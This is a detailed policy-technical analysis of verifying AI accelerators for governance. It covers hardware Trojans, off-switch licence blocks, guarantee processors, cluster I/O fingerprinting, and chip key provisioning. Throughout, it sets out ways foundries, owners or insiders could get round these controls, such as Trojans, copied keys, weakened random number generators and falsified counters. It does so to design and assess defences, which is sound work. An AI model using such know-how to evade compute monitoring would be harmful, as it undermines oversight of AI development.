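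A foundry making the first masks for a new AI accelerator would have no working chip to study, but it could easily get one once sales begin. NDIA notes that foundries periodically replace worn masks, especially for chips they make in large numbers. A foundry could therefore buy one of the first accelerators, work out its key and alter the next set of masks. So inspectors should keep taking samples after the first production run.

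*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) combines the two defenses by locking the transistor layers and putting the key in the wiring that the trusted foundry adds. In its tests, even an attacker assumed to be unusually capable could not break the scheme. But a designer would again need two foundries willing to work together.

Even a sound lock has limited value for a governance feature. It may stop a foundry from understanding a circuit, but a foundry that can recognize the one signal it wants to change may not need the key. Locking also doesn't help a verifier that distrusts the designer, because the designer chooses the key. China, for example, would have to get the key from Nvidia to check what a locked Nvidia chip does.

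### Filling the empty space

Cells usually occupy only 60 to 70 percent of the space available for them, because the wires need room. Designers put filler in the rest, and a foundry can replace filler with a Trojan without affecting how the chip works. Designers can instead fill the space with working cells that form a self-test circuit. If the foundry removes some of them, the test should fail. Filling the whole chip this way leaves too little room for the wires, so later versions of this method fill only the space near security-critical circuits.

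Trippel and colleagues developed their framework at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to measure what such defenses leave exposed. The designer first marks the critical signals, such as the output of an operation counter. The software finds the wires that carry or influence these signals. It then measures how much contiguous empty space a Trojan could use, how much of each critical wire is blocked by other components, and how far the empty space is from the wire.

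For blockage, it uses the formula

*b* = ⅔*s* + ⅓*a*,

where *s* is the blocked share of the wire's sides within its own layer and *a* is the blocked share above and below. The weights reflect the fact that four of a wire's six sides are in its own layer. If other components block 90 percent of those sides and 60 percent of the area above and below, the score is 80 percent.

The software compares these measurements with a list of known Trojans and counts the places where each would fit, so the best possible result is zero. The layout is divided into small sites. The smallest Trojan on the list needs two cells, which take up 20 sites, and the largest needs 187 cells and 2,553 sites.

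The researchers made 60 layouts of a small processor, varying the density, clock speed and signal timing. Packing the cells more tightly removed many of the large gaps, but some remained even at 90 percent density. Targeted filling, tested on the processor and two other designs, reduced the number of possible attacks. Across the defenses that had some effect, tens to thousands of possible attacks remained. The researchers recommend also crowding the critical wires so that a Trojan has nowhere to connect.

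Analyzing a processor layout took between 38 seconds and 18 minutes, so a verifier with the layout file could quickly repeat the designer's analysis. A score of zero would be useful evidence only about the Trojans on the list. The framework covers added circuitry but not swapped cells, which need no extra space. Designers can make swaps easier to detect by excluding the lookalike cells discussed earlier. The tests were also limited to a 45-nanometer process and circuits far smaller than an AI accelerator.

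*Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022) questions whether a dense layout is enough. It argues that 20 sites are likely to remain even in a very dense layout, and that a foundry could rearrange the circuit to make room before adding its Trojan. Trippel and colleagues had considered such rearrangement extremely difficult. That is probably true for a lone employee with an hour or two, but a foundry's managers could assign a team to it for weeks.

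*TroLLoc* (2024) combines a hardened layout with logic locking. Researchers have also begun to compare methods on common problems. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (2025) cites layout-security contests held at a chip design conference in 2022 and 2023, and a 2024 paper that used simulation to assess how vulnerable layouts are.

### Ten thousand off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's September 2025 proposal for thousands of licence-checking blocks on each chip, relies on repetition instead of withholding anything from the foundry. Each block controls an operation the chip needs, such as addition or sending data in the right direction. Every block follows the same steps:

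1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
2. The chip sends the nonce to an authorizer, such as a regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
3. To approve further use, the authorizer signs a licence for that nonce with a private key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
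5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls until it receives another licence.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10^13 licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 10^−25. Extracting the public key doesn't help the owner either, because the key can check licences but not create them.

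The authorizer never has to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't immediately shut down a data center. Several parties could also share control of the signing keys, so that none could issue licences alone. But if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would eventually stop for good, so the authorizer would need backups in different places.

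The signature check takes up most of each block. Petrie cites a compact circuit with about 9,000 gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Designers would still have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the chip, and a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

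### Why repetition stops an owner but not a foundry

An owner who wants to disable the blocks in a finished chip has to edit them one at a time, without damaging the operations they control. Suppose an attacker has to edit all 10,000 blocks, and each edit has a 99.9 percent chance of success. The chance that every edit succeeds is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. If each edit had a 99.99 percent chance of success, the attacker would succeed with 37 percent of chips. But unlocking 10,000 chips would still take 100 million edits. At one edit per minute, a single machine would need about 190 years. Petrie adds that the features on advanced AI chips are smaller than the resolution of the most common editing tools, and that critical transistors could sit right next to the logic they control, so that an imprecise edit would break the chip.

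None of this stops a foundry that changes the layout before making the masks. If all 10,000 blocks share one design, the foundry only has to find a weakness once, and software can then make the same change to every copy. A backdoor in the shared design would reach every block without any effort by the foundry.

Repetition also makes the blocks easier to recognize. Perez and Pagliarini raise this problem for split manufacturing, where an attacker who reconstructs one copy of a repeated block may be able to work out the others.

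The copies do help inspectors, though. If the foundry altered half the blocks on a chip, inspectors who imaged ten at random would have a 99.9 percent chance of imaging at least one altered block. But if the foundry swapped a cell for a lookalike, inspectors could miss the change in every copy.

### Varied blocks and a sample under the microscope

Petrie's main remedy for a flaw in the common design is to put several independently designed blocks on each chip. Suppose an adversary has probability *p* of finding a change that disables one design and escapes inspection. If it must defeat *m* designs and its chances are independent, it succeeds with probability *p*^*m*. If *p* is 50 percent, the adversary has a 50 percent chance of defeating 10,000 copies of one design but about a 6 percent chance of defeating four different designs. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because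 designs that use the same cells can share the same weakness. Designers would therefore need to exclude lookalike cells from every design.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also suggests making several physical layouts of the same circuit. The foundry would have to work out where to tamper with each one, which would take longer but might not stop a well-staffed team. Blocks that check licences in different ways would give more protection. Some could use signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, in case attackers learn to forge ordinary signatures.

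Other blocks would need no random numbers, because each would make its nonces from its own identity number and a count of the licences it has used. The doping attack described earlier would then have no random number generator to weaken. The block records each licence by permanently changing one bit of memory. Daily licences for five years need 1,825 such bits, and Petrie allows 2,000. But several blocks would probably share the voltage source that writes this memory, so an attacker could try to disable them together.

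A third kind of block uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer and accepts a licence only if it reveals 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. A hundred monthly licences would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. On average, an attacker who had seen them all would know 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest:

2^25 ≈ 34 million possibilities.

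At one guess per second, trying every possibility would take just over a year. But whoever writes the secret bits into the chip could keep a copy, a risk the main design avoids by storing no secrets.

Petrie's remedy for tampering during design or manufacture is to audit the design and image a random sample of chips. Varied blocks add to this work. With four designs, inspectors would need to study all four and image at least one block of each. At the earlier estimate of under an hour of beam time per block, imaging one of each would take less than four hours per chip, not counting preparation. Inspectors should also read the public key in the silicon, because whoever holds the matching private key can issue licences.

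Petrie also recommends auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for calculations and data. Ruling out a bypass that the foundry added later could mean checking most of the chip. NDIA estimated in 2017 that taking apart and checking a 14-nanometer die of 25 square millimeters cost about $200,000. At the same price per unit of area, checking an H100 would cost about $6.5 million, before any extra charge for its finer 4-nanometer process.

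## Putting the governance function on a separate chip

The governance function could sit on a second, much smaller chip that checks what the accelerator does. The sceptic's first premise requires silicon that matches a design the verifier has examined, and the small chip could meet that requirement in place of the accelerator. The verifier would then not have to trust the accelerator or search it for a hidden bypass. TSMC would still make the accelerator, but an alteration to it would matter only if the small chip failed to detect the effects.

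### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2015) proposes an extreme version of this idea using ASICs, which are chips built for one particular task. An untrusted foundry with an advanced process makes a fast chip, the prover, which does a calculation and proves that the answer is right. A trusted foundry with older equipment makes a slower chip, here called the checker, which tests the proof.

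The calculation has to consist of layers, each with *G* additions or multiplications of whole numbers. After each operation, the chips keep only the remainder from dividing by a large prime, *p*. Number the layers backward from the output, which is layer 0, and let *V*ᵢ(*g*) be the result of operation *g* in layer *i*. Then

*V*ᵢ₋₁(*g*) = Σ [add(*g*, *a*, *b*) × (*V*ᵢ(*a*) + *V*ᵢ(*b*)) + mult(*g*, *a*, *b*) × *V*ᵢ(*a*) × *V*ᵢ(*b*)],

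where the sum covers every pair of operations *a* and *b* in layer *i*. The term add(*g*, *a*, *b*) is 1 if *g* adds the results of *a* and *b*, and 0 otherwise. The term mult(*g*, *a*, *b*) does the same for multiplication. The chips then follow these steps:

1. The prover sends its output to the checker.
2. The checker uses random numbers to combine the whole output into one value. By the formula, this value must equal a certain sum over the layer before.
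3. The sum is too long for the checker to work out, so the prover breaks it down in a series of short messages, and the checker answers each with a new random number. This turns the claim about the output into a claim about one random combination of results in the layer before.
4. The chips repeat this for each layer until the claim is about the original inputs, which the checker has and can test directly.

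A prover that gives a wrong answer has to keep making false claims about earlier layers, and the last one will almost certainly conflict with the inputs. With *d* layers and *G* outputs, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is less than

(log₂*G* + 5*d* log₂*G*) / *p*.

For 20 layers of 16,384 operations and *p* = 2^61 − 1, this limit is about 6 × 10^−16. It holds no matter how the foundry altered the prover.

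The checker saves less work than one might expect. Doing this calculation directly takes about 328,000 operations. If half are multiplications, which use most of the energy, that is 164,000 multiplications. Checking the proof takes about 100,000, according to Wahby and colleagues' simplified formula, 7*d* log₂*G* + 6*G*.

The researchers designed both chips but did not manufacture them. They estimated the resources the chips would need from simulations and a model, mostly assuming a 350-nanometer process for the checker and a 7-nanometer process for the prover. The pair beat a trusted chip working alone only if the prover's process was more than a decade ahead and the calculation consisted of tens of thousands of suitable operations. For a transform used in signal processing, the pair roughly matched the trusted chip at 1,024 inputs and did two to three times better at larger sizes. Even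 then, it needed orders of magnitude more resources than using the fast chip without checking its work. The checker also needed fresh data, prepared in advance, for every run. At 10,000 runs per second, a 10-terabyte drive would hold enough for about a day.

AI accelerators are a poor fit for this method. They mostly multiply and add, but they also use rounded decimal numbers and functions that involve comparisons, both of which take a lot of computation to express in the required form. The technology gap is also too small in the United States, where the accredited 12-nanometer process is only about five years older than the 3-nanometer process behind Nvidia's newest chips. A proof that an answer is correct also does not show what else the chip was doing.

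A decade later, proofs are still not the first choice. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya mainly relies on repeating some of the work and keeps zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the claim they prove, as a backup until they mature. A small trusted device picks a past calculation at random, gives its inputs to a spare accelerator and compares the result with the original. The spare never receives the original result, so it cannot copy it. This takes much less computation than proving everything, but it requires different machines to produce exactly the same numbers. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that does this for language models on several Nvidia GPUs by controlling the order of the arithmetic.

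### Where a guarantee processor could go

The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose would monitor an accelerator's data and apply rules, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run, without proving that every answer is correct. They prefer to make it an interlock on the accelerator's data path, where it could also encrypt outgoing data and control which other devices get the keys. It could then identify which accelerators were working together.

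To count the operations behind a model, each processor would keep a list of how many operations each accelerator had contributed to its data. It would send the list with any data, and the receiving processor would merge it with its own list, keeping the higher count for each accelerator. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If A added that to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes they exchange.

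The processor could go in several places.

| Location | Manufacturers to trust | What the processor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | The accelerator's foundry | Whatever the designer connects to it, including instructions and memory |
| Chiplet (a separate small die in the same package) | The chiplet's foundry and the packager | Data that the packager's wiring sends through it |
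| Inside the high-bandwidth memory | The memory maker and the packager | The model and other working data |
| Network card | The makers of the card and its chips, and the server assembler | Traffic to other servers, plus memory contents as the accelerator reports them |
| Plug-in management module | The makers of the module and its chips, and the server assembler | Power use and possibly memory contents, but not the main flow of data |

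A block on the die can best observe the chip's activity and is the hardest to remove, but it doesn't address distrust of the foundry because the same foundry makes it. The memory option depends on products that memory makers are still developing. A management module is easy to replace with a governance version, but an attacker could more easily feed it false readings because the accelerator's data does not pass through it.

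Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to start. Amazon already puts its own cards in Nvidia's racks, so switching suppliers is clearly possible. They estimate that add-on hardware could be in use within two to four years if integration is easy. If accelerator designers had to build the feature in, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

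### An accredited processor beside a TSMC accelerator

Suppose GlobalFoundries makes a guarantee processor on its accredited 12-nanometer process, and a server maker mounts it on the network card that connects an H100 made by TSMC to the rest of the data center.

The processor has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory and 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring accelerators, but only 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads to the wider network. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 75 operations to encrypt each byte, the network traffic needs

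128 × 10^9 × 75 ≈ 10^13 operations per second,

or about 0.5 percent of the H100's peak capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. Encrypting the memory traffic would take 11 percent. A small 12-nanometer chip would probably struggle with that, but dedicated encryption circuits might handle the network traffic. If they could not, the ordinary card could do the encryption while the guarantee processor read the data in the card's buffer, though the verifier would then have to trust more of the card.

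Petrie and Aarne would also like the processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. As a rough guide to the size of such a unit, 1/192 of the H100's 80 billion transistors is about 417 million. If the 12-nanometer process fits a quarter as many transistors per square millimeter as the H100's process, that many transistors would occupy about 17 square millimeters.

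A chip of that size is much easier to inspect. At the fastest electron microscope setting considered earlier, imaging one layer would take about 25 days. One microscope could image the transistors and, say, 12 layers of wiring in about 11 months, compared with 70 years for an H100. The designer could leave out lookalike cells and publish the whole design, because it would contain none of Nvidia's secrets. If the chip were made on a 28-nanometer process instead, inspectors could use methods that researchers have already tested on whole chips, but the processor would be larger or slower.

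The US export office could accept the foundry's accreditation as evidence that the processor is sound. China could not rely on that accreditation, but its engineers could open and inspect a random sample of the processors. China could also ask for its own processor, made by SMIC, to be placed on the same path. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on processors from several manufacturers and comparing the results. With three processors, the majority result could decide. If there were only two and both had to approve, a compromised Chinese processor could shut down American accelerators, which the United States would be unlikely to accept.

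A processor on the network card would miss some traffic, such as the data that the 72 accelerators in an Nvidia NVL72 rack exchange without using the card. This gap matters little for a limit on large training runs. At the 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip assumed earlier, one rack would need 11 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. With chips five times as fast, it would still need more than two years.

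The extra hardware would also have to be cheap enough for buyers to accept. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a 1 to 2 percent increase in cost would ordinarily be tolerable, or 5 percent if regulations required it. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $300 to $600, or up to $1,500.

### Keeping the processor attached

The owner could, however, pull out the card and plug in an ordinary one. Treaty inspectors might notice on their next visit, but the export office could not count on finding a smuggled accelerator again. A designer could make the accelerator unable to run without its guarantee processor, but the accelerator's own circuits would have to enforce this, so the verifier would have to trust TSMC's silicon again. The export office might accept that, but China would not.

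A better answer is to put the accelerator and the guarantee processor in one tamper-responsive enclosure. If someone broke in, capacitors could send a burst of high voltage through the accelerator and destroy it. This would require no change to the accelerator's die. The enclosure also has to protect the connection between the two chips, or an owner could cut that connection and route the data around the guarantee processor.

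Such an enclosure would be difficult to build for AI hardware. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the protective wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe, or a closed cooling loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside. Hardware also fails often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. Technicians could not keep opening sealed enclosures for repairs, so operators might have to install spare accelerators inside and stop using the ones that fail.

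Somebody could also divert accelerators before they receive their guarantee processors. A governance block on the accelerator die avoids this because the same masks print it on every chip. With a separate processor, the verifier must know how many accelerators leave the factory and match each one to an enclosure.

Packaging is a weak point for the chiplet. Even if an accredited foundry makes it perfectly, TSMC, which packages most accelerators, could add a hidden wire that bypasses it or replace it with a copy. Wahby and colleagues leave this problem to a trusted integrator, who must make sure that the fast chip connects only to the checker and might give the two chips separate power supplies. A network card is safer in this respect. Inspectors could keep a guarded stock of cards, install them themselves, and trace the connections on the circuit board, which are far larger than those inside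 a package. They would still need to look for a second route out of the accelerator, such as an undeclared cable or a radio transmitter.

### Monitoring the whole cluster

A verifier could move its equipment even further from the accelerators. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, one of which uses network taps to intercept the data that AI chips exchange with one another. Some versions of these taps could fit existing hardware. A verifier could instead monitor only the cables that connect the data center to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that all data entering or leaving the data center would pass through.

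The gateway computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and does not reveal the contents. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to computers in a guarded facility, which repeat the calculations and report whether those calculations followed the rules. If the owner has altered or deleted the data, it cannot produce anything that matches the hash.

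Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The verifier supplies the hashing device, and an optical splitter sends the owner a copy of everything that device transmits. The owner can compute the same hashes and confirm that the device sent nothing else. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The American owner and the Chinese verifier could each use chips from their own countries, and TSMC could make the accelerators without either government having to trust the company. Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to making processors that rival states can both trust. According to the working paper, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to do this for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

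A separate chip is the best answer to the first premise, because the verifier needs to trust only silicon from its own suppliers. But this approach requires much tighter physical control of the data center. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters, what equipment they touch and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. Seals on the hardware would be only an extra layer of defense.

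The gateway also has to stop the owner from hiding messages in permitted traffic. It overwrites unused or arbitrary fields in each packet and changes the timing. Where it needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them so that neither can choose the result. Smuggling out a secretly trained model with a trillion one-byte parameters through a hidden channel of 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years. But an employee could carry the model out on a drive in minutes, and the owner could also use it inside the data center.

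Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya wants a complete system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to be installed within weeks or months. The system still needs engineering and adversarial testing. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress.

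### What an untrusted accelerator could hide

A device outside the accelerator can monitor its inputs and outputs, but not everything that happens inside it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could count operations using the accelerator's performance counters, the code it runs or its power use. A foundry could falsify the counters, or make the accelerator return false data when the guarantee processor tries to read its memory.

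Repeating a random sample of the work would expose many false reports. If an accelerator gave false results for 10 percent of the calculations it declared, 29 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But these checks cover only declared calculations, so they would miss an accelerator that did all of its declared work correctly and ran undeclared calculations in its idle time.

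A verifier can limit undeclared work by filling the accelerator's memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else. It then asks for random pieces of the data and times the answers. An accelerator that had secretly kept other data would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Cankaya gives a typical delay of about 100 nanoseconds for a server's own memory and 1 to 2 microseconds for another server's. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, so the verifier could not repeat this constantly. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

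Power readings are harder for a foundry to falsify, because the verifier can install the meters outside the chip. Baker and colleagues propose using them to estimate the total amount of computing in a data center and comparing it with the declared amount. If 1,600 Blackwell chips ran at full power while reporting no work, they would draw about 1.9 megawatts that the owner could not easily explain. It would be harder to catch 16,000 chips that each left out a tenth of their work, because the owner could blame inefficient software. To test that excuse, inspectors would need to know how efficiently the declared work should have run, and Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the unsolved problems.

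## Keys and identities given to chips during manufacture

An accelerator or a guarantee processor signs its reports with a private key so that the verifier knows which chip sent them. If somebody else has a copy of that key, the signature no longer proves this, even if the foundry made the chip exactly to its layout. Suppose the operator of a data center with 10,000 accelerators has obtained all their keys. One ordinary server could then sign reports for every chip, giving any location, firmware or operation count the operator chose, and the real accelerators could be used for undeclared work. If the verifier challenged each chip once a minute, the server would need to produce only 167 signatures a second.

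Images of a chip would not reveal whether someone had copied its key, because any copies are stored elsewhere. An image sharp enough to read every fuse would give the inspector the key but would not show who else had it. Flashbots likewise distinguishes Trojans, which always change the chip physically, from compromised keys, which need not leave any trace on it.

### How a chip gets its key

*A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025), an Internet Engineering Task Force working document, describes three ways to give a device a private key.

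The factory can generate the key on its own computers and load it into the chip. Factory computers can have a better source of random numbers than the chip, and the production line doesn't have to wait for a certificate. But factory staff, or an intruder on the factory's network, could copy the key. They would have less time to do so if the factory deleted its copy immediately after loading, although the verifier would have to trust that it had.

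Alternatively, the chip can generate the key itself and send out only the public half. The danger then is a poor random number generator, and Richardson cites a successful attack on devices with this weakness. A foundry could create the weakness deliberately, as in the doping attack described earlier, which left about 2^32 possibilities. A careless version would be easy to catch without a microscope. If 4 million chips all picked their keys from the same 2^32, the expected number of pairs with identical keys would be

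(4 × 10^6)² / (2 × 2^32) ≈ 1,900.

A verifier who compared the public keys would notice the duplicates, but there would be no duplicates if each chip's key came from a different set.

In the third method, the chipmaker puts a secret seed into each chip and sends a copy to the company that builds the device. The chip and the company both calculate the same private key from the seed. The company certifies the matching public key and should then destroy its copy of the private key. Staff at both companies, and whoever carries the seeds between them, could copy the secret.

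Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may get access to a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery. If the chip's protections are not yet active, some of them might be able to extract even a key that the chip generated itself.

### Who vouches for the key

A public key is useful to a verifier only if someone it trusts confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The confirmation is a certificate, usually signed by the manufacturer. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, has a documented procedure for this. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes these steps:

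1. A test machine unlocks the blank chip and checks that it works.
2. The machine programs the passwords that control later changes of state, then moves the chip into its manufacturing state.
3. It runs a sequence that programs a 64-byte secret seed into the chip's fuses. The chip derives its identity key from this seed.
4. The chip produces a certificate request, with a code that lets the factory authenticate it.
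5. A guarded signing computer on an isolated network checks the code and signs the certificate.
6. The test machine moves the chip into its production state. The chip can never return to an earlier state, and debugging it now requires a signed authorization.

If the test machine supplies the seed, whoever controls the machine could keep a copy and calculate the chip's key. Someone who controls the signing computer could instead certify a key that has never been in a chip. Software on an ordinary server could then use that key to pass as an accelerator, and inspectors would have no chip to examine.

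For the switch trays that connect accelerators in a rack, Nvidia describes dividing the power to issue certificates among a root authority, a second authority at its headquarters, and others for each manufacturing facility. The facility authorities certify individual devices, so an intruder at one facility could perhaps issue false certificates there without gaining access to headquarters.

Checking the signatures also depends on Nvidia, which runs both the attestation service described earlier and the service that reports whether certificates are still valid. Using another company's verifier may not remove this dependence. For example, Intel checks reports from its own processors but forwards those from Nvidia's GPUs to Nvidia's service. The US export office could probably accept this arrangement, but China would still have to trust an American company.

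### Making the key inside the chip

Flashbots rejects loading keys from outside and proposes a memory whose only input wires come from the chip's own random number generator. To load a key it already knew, the factory would have to add a connection, which inspectors could look for in the silicon. The verifier would still need to check that nothing else on the chip could read the key out.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) gets its key from tiny random differences that arise during manufacture. The chip measures these differences whenever it needs the key and corrects small errors so the key is always the same. In theory, no foundry can control its process precisely enough to make two identical PUFs, and opening the chip to study the PUF should disturb it and destroy the key.

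But a factory doesn't need to clone the circuit if it can read the output. Richardson notes that some chipmakers use a PUF to generate the secret seed in the shared-seed method, so another company receives a copy of the seed. A foundry could also change the doping to make the PUF's output easier to guess. Flashbots considers this perhaps the hardest kind of change to detect with infrared imaging.

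Flashbots recommends combining a physical unclonable function with a random number generator, and waiting to generate the random key until inspectors have verified the chip or the operator has received it. Companies that handled the chip earlier would then have no random key to copy. Under a treaty, American operators and Chinese inspectors could watch each accelerator generate its key in the data center. They would still need to test the generator's output and image sample chips for evidence that the generator was sound.

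Caliptra has four 8-byte slots for random numbers added after manufacture. Someone with a factory copy of the seed could not calculate keys that also depend on these numbers. This is good protection for an owner who distrusts the factory, but it does little for China if the American owner chooses the numbers.

Data-center operators also want to issue their own certificates. CHIPS Alliance (2026) previewed an October talk by engineers from Google and AMD on a specification for doing so independently of the manufacturer. The chip would generate a new key and link it to its existing identity in a signed request. However, a cheater with a copy of the original key might make the same request for a new key held on a server. Inspectors would therefore need to be at the chip when it made the request and confirm that it came from that chip.

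### Storing only a public key

Some governance features don't need a secret on the chip. The main version of Petrie's off-switch, for example, stores only the licence issuer's public key. Richardson explains that disclosing such a key usually does no harm, but replacing it, deleting it or adding another one does. Inspectors can look for those changes. A common type of public key is only 32 bytes long. Every chip of a model can have the same key, so checking a random sample gives good evidence about the rest.

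A public key on the chip is enough for an operating licence, because the chip only has to check the issuer's signature. Attestation, location checks and signed operation counts require the verifier to identify the chip, so they all need a private key on it.

The issuer also has to protect its own private key for as long as the chips are in use. If that key leaks and the public key is fixed in the silicon, the only remedy may be to replace the chips.

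### Several certifiers, and revocation

A manufacturer can make false certificates harder to issue by splitting its signing key among *n* people, so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it but fewer cannot. Richardson cites a suggestion to set *n* = 2*k* − 1, which requires a simple majority, such as three of five holders. This is a strong defense against one corrupt employee, but China would gain little if all five worked for Nvidia, because the US government might be able to compel three of them.

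China could instead require each chip to have two certificates, one from Nvidia and one from China's own inspectors. Neither side could then create credentials for a nonexistent chip without the other. The second certificate would not secure a key that somebody had already copied, so the inspectors should sign only keys they had watched the chips generate.

Revocation cancels certificates after something has gone wrong. If investigators discovered that a test machine had copied every key it loaded for a month, they couldn't tell which copies someone had used, so they would have to revoke the certificates of all the chips that passed through the machine in that time. Honest owners would then need new keys and certificates, which their chips might not accept. Richardson warns that an attacker who steals a certifying authority's key can revoke genuine identities as well as forge new ones.

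Flashbots suggests making each chip answer a random challenge every few minutes or hours, because extracting a key in a laboratory usually takes the chip offline. This would help against an owner who attacks a chip after delivery, but it would not reveal a copy of the key made at the factory, since the real chip would never miss a challenge.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Open roots of trust let outsiders study the circuits that handle a chip's keys. One of them, OpenTitan, is maintained by the nonprofit lowRISC and is available as a separate security chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing an OpenTitan chip made by Nuvoton were on sale. Google expected to deploy OpenTitan in its data centers later that year. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC is working with Google and lowRISC to find weaknesses in the finished chip.

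Caliptra is a block that designers build into a larger chip. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. The complete system has 1,640,145 logic gates, and outside firms help verify each release, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or less than 0.01 percent of the H100's total. At the H100's average density, they would occupy about 0.07 square millimeters. One electron microscope could image 21 layers of that area in about two days at the fastest setting considered earlier, not counting preparation or Caliptra's memories.

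Inspectors also need the layout to use those images. Flashbots notes that OpenTitan has published much of its design but not its layout, because foundries keep the details of their processes secret. An outsider can therefore look for flaws in the design but can't easily confirm that a particular chip matches it.

Caliptra's openness also doesn't extend to the factory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the project's specification, calls security during manufacturing critical for protecting the chip's secrets but leaves it out of scope, along with integration at the foundry. The specification lists malicious manufacturing as a threat to the seed and addresses it by scrambling the stored seed with a key built into the circuit and shared by a whole class of chips. That might stop a testing contractor, but the foundry has the layout and could presumably work out the key.

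Public evidence does not tie Caliptra to a particular AI accelerator on sale. Google (2024) describes a server architecture that uses Caliptra in processors, GPUs and Google's own AI accelerators, called TPUs, but names no model. Dark Reading's *Chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon* reported in 2024 that Google was adding Caliptra to its own designs and working with suppliers to include it in theirs. Bryankel claims broad adoption, also without naming an AI chip. For OpenTitan, public evidence confirms its use in laptops. Google (2024) also lists it as part of the company's Titan security chips, although in March 2026 Google was still preparing to deploy OpenTitan in its data centers.

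### Tracing chips through the supply chain

Even with a sound key, a verifier can't determine how many chips exist. At a NIST workshop in April 2025, chip companies made tracing chips their top priority, and NIST held a second workshop on the subject on January 27, 2026. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, report broad agreement that no company could solve the problem alone. But few participants wanted to replace their own tracking systems with a universal one. They were willing to agree on standards and terminology but not to expose proprietary data, and they had no consensus on who should pay. Packages that combine chiplets from several vendors make tracing harder because a buyer has to trace every supplier.

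The published agenda for NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* lists speakers from AMD, Intel and Google, but none from Nvidia or TSMC. Cloud and chip companies aimed to agree within six months on the minimum data each chip's record should contain, and to hold a trial about six months after that. Participants from the car industry raised the problem of verifying data from foreign sources, which a treaty inspectorate would also face. NIST planned to start building a prototype in mid-2026 and would probably hold another workshop in spring 2027.

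### A tamper-evident log at TSMC

TSMC could make its existing records harder to falsify without waiting for an industry standard, according to Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. Chips commonly carry an identifier that gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. The factory burns this identifier into fuses while testing the wafer, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. An owner could damage the identifier by blowing more fuses but could not easily change it to a chosen value. Cankaya infers that TSMC keeps a record of these identifiers because it needs them to track production faults.

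The post was prompted partly by smuggling. In December 2025 US authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. An insider could help such a network by deleting the diverted chips from TSMC's database. Cankaya proposes that TSMC prevent this with a Merkle tree, which works as follows:

1. TSMC computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each chip's record.
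2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains.
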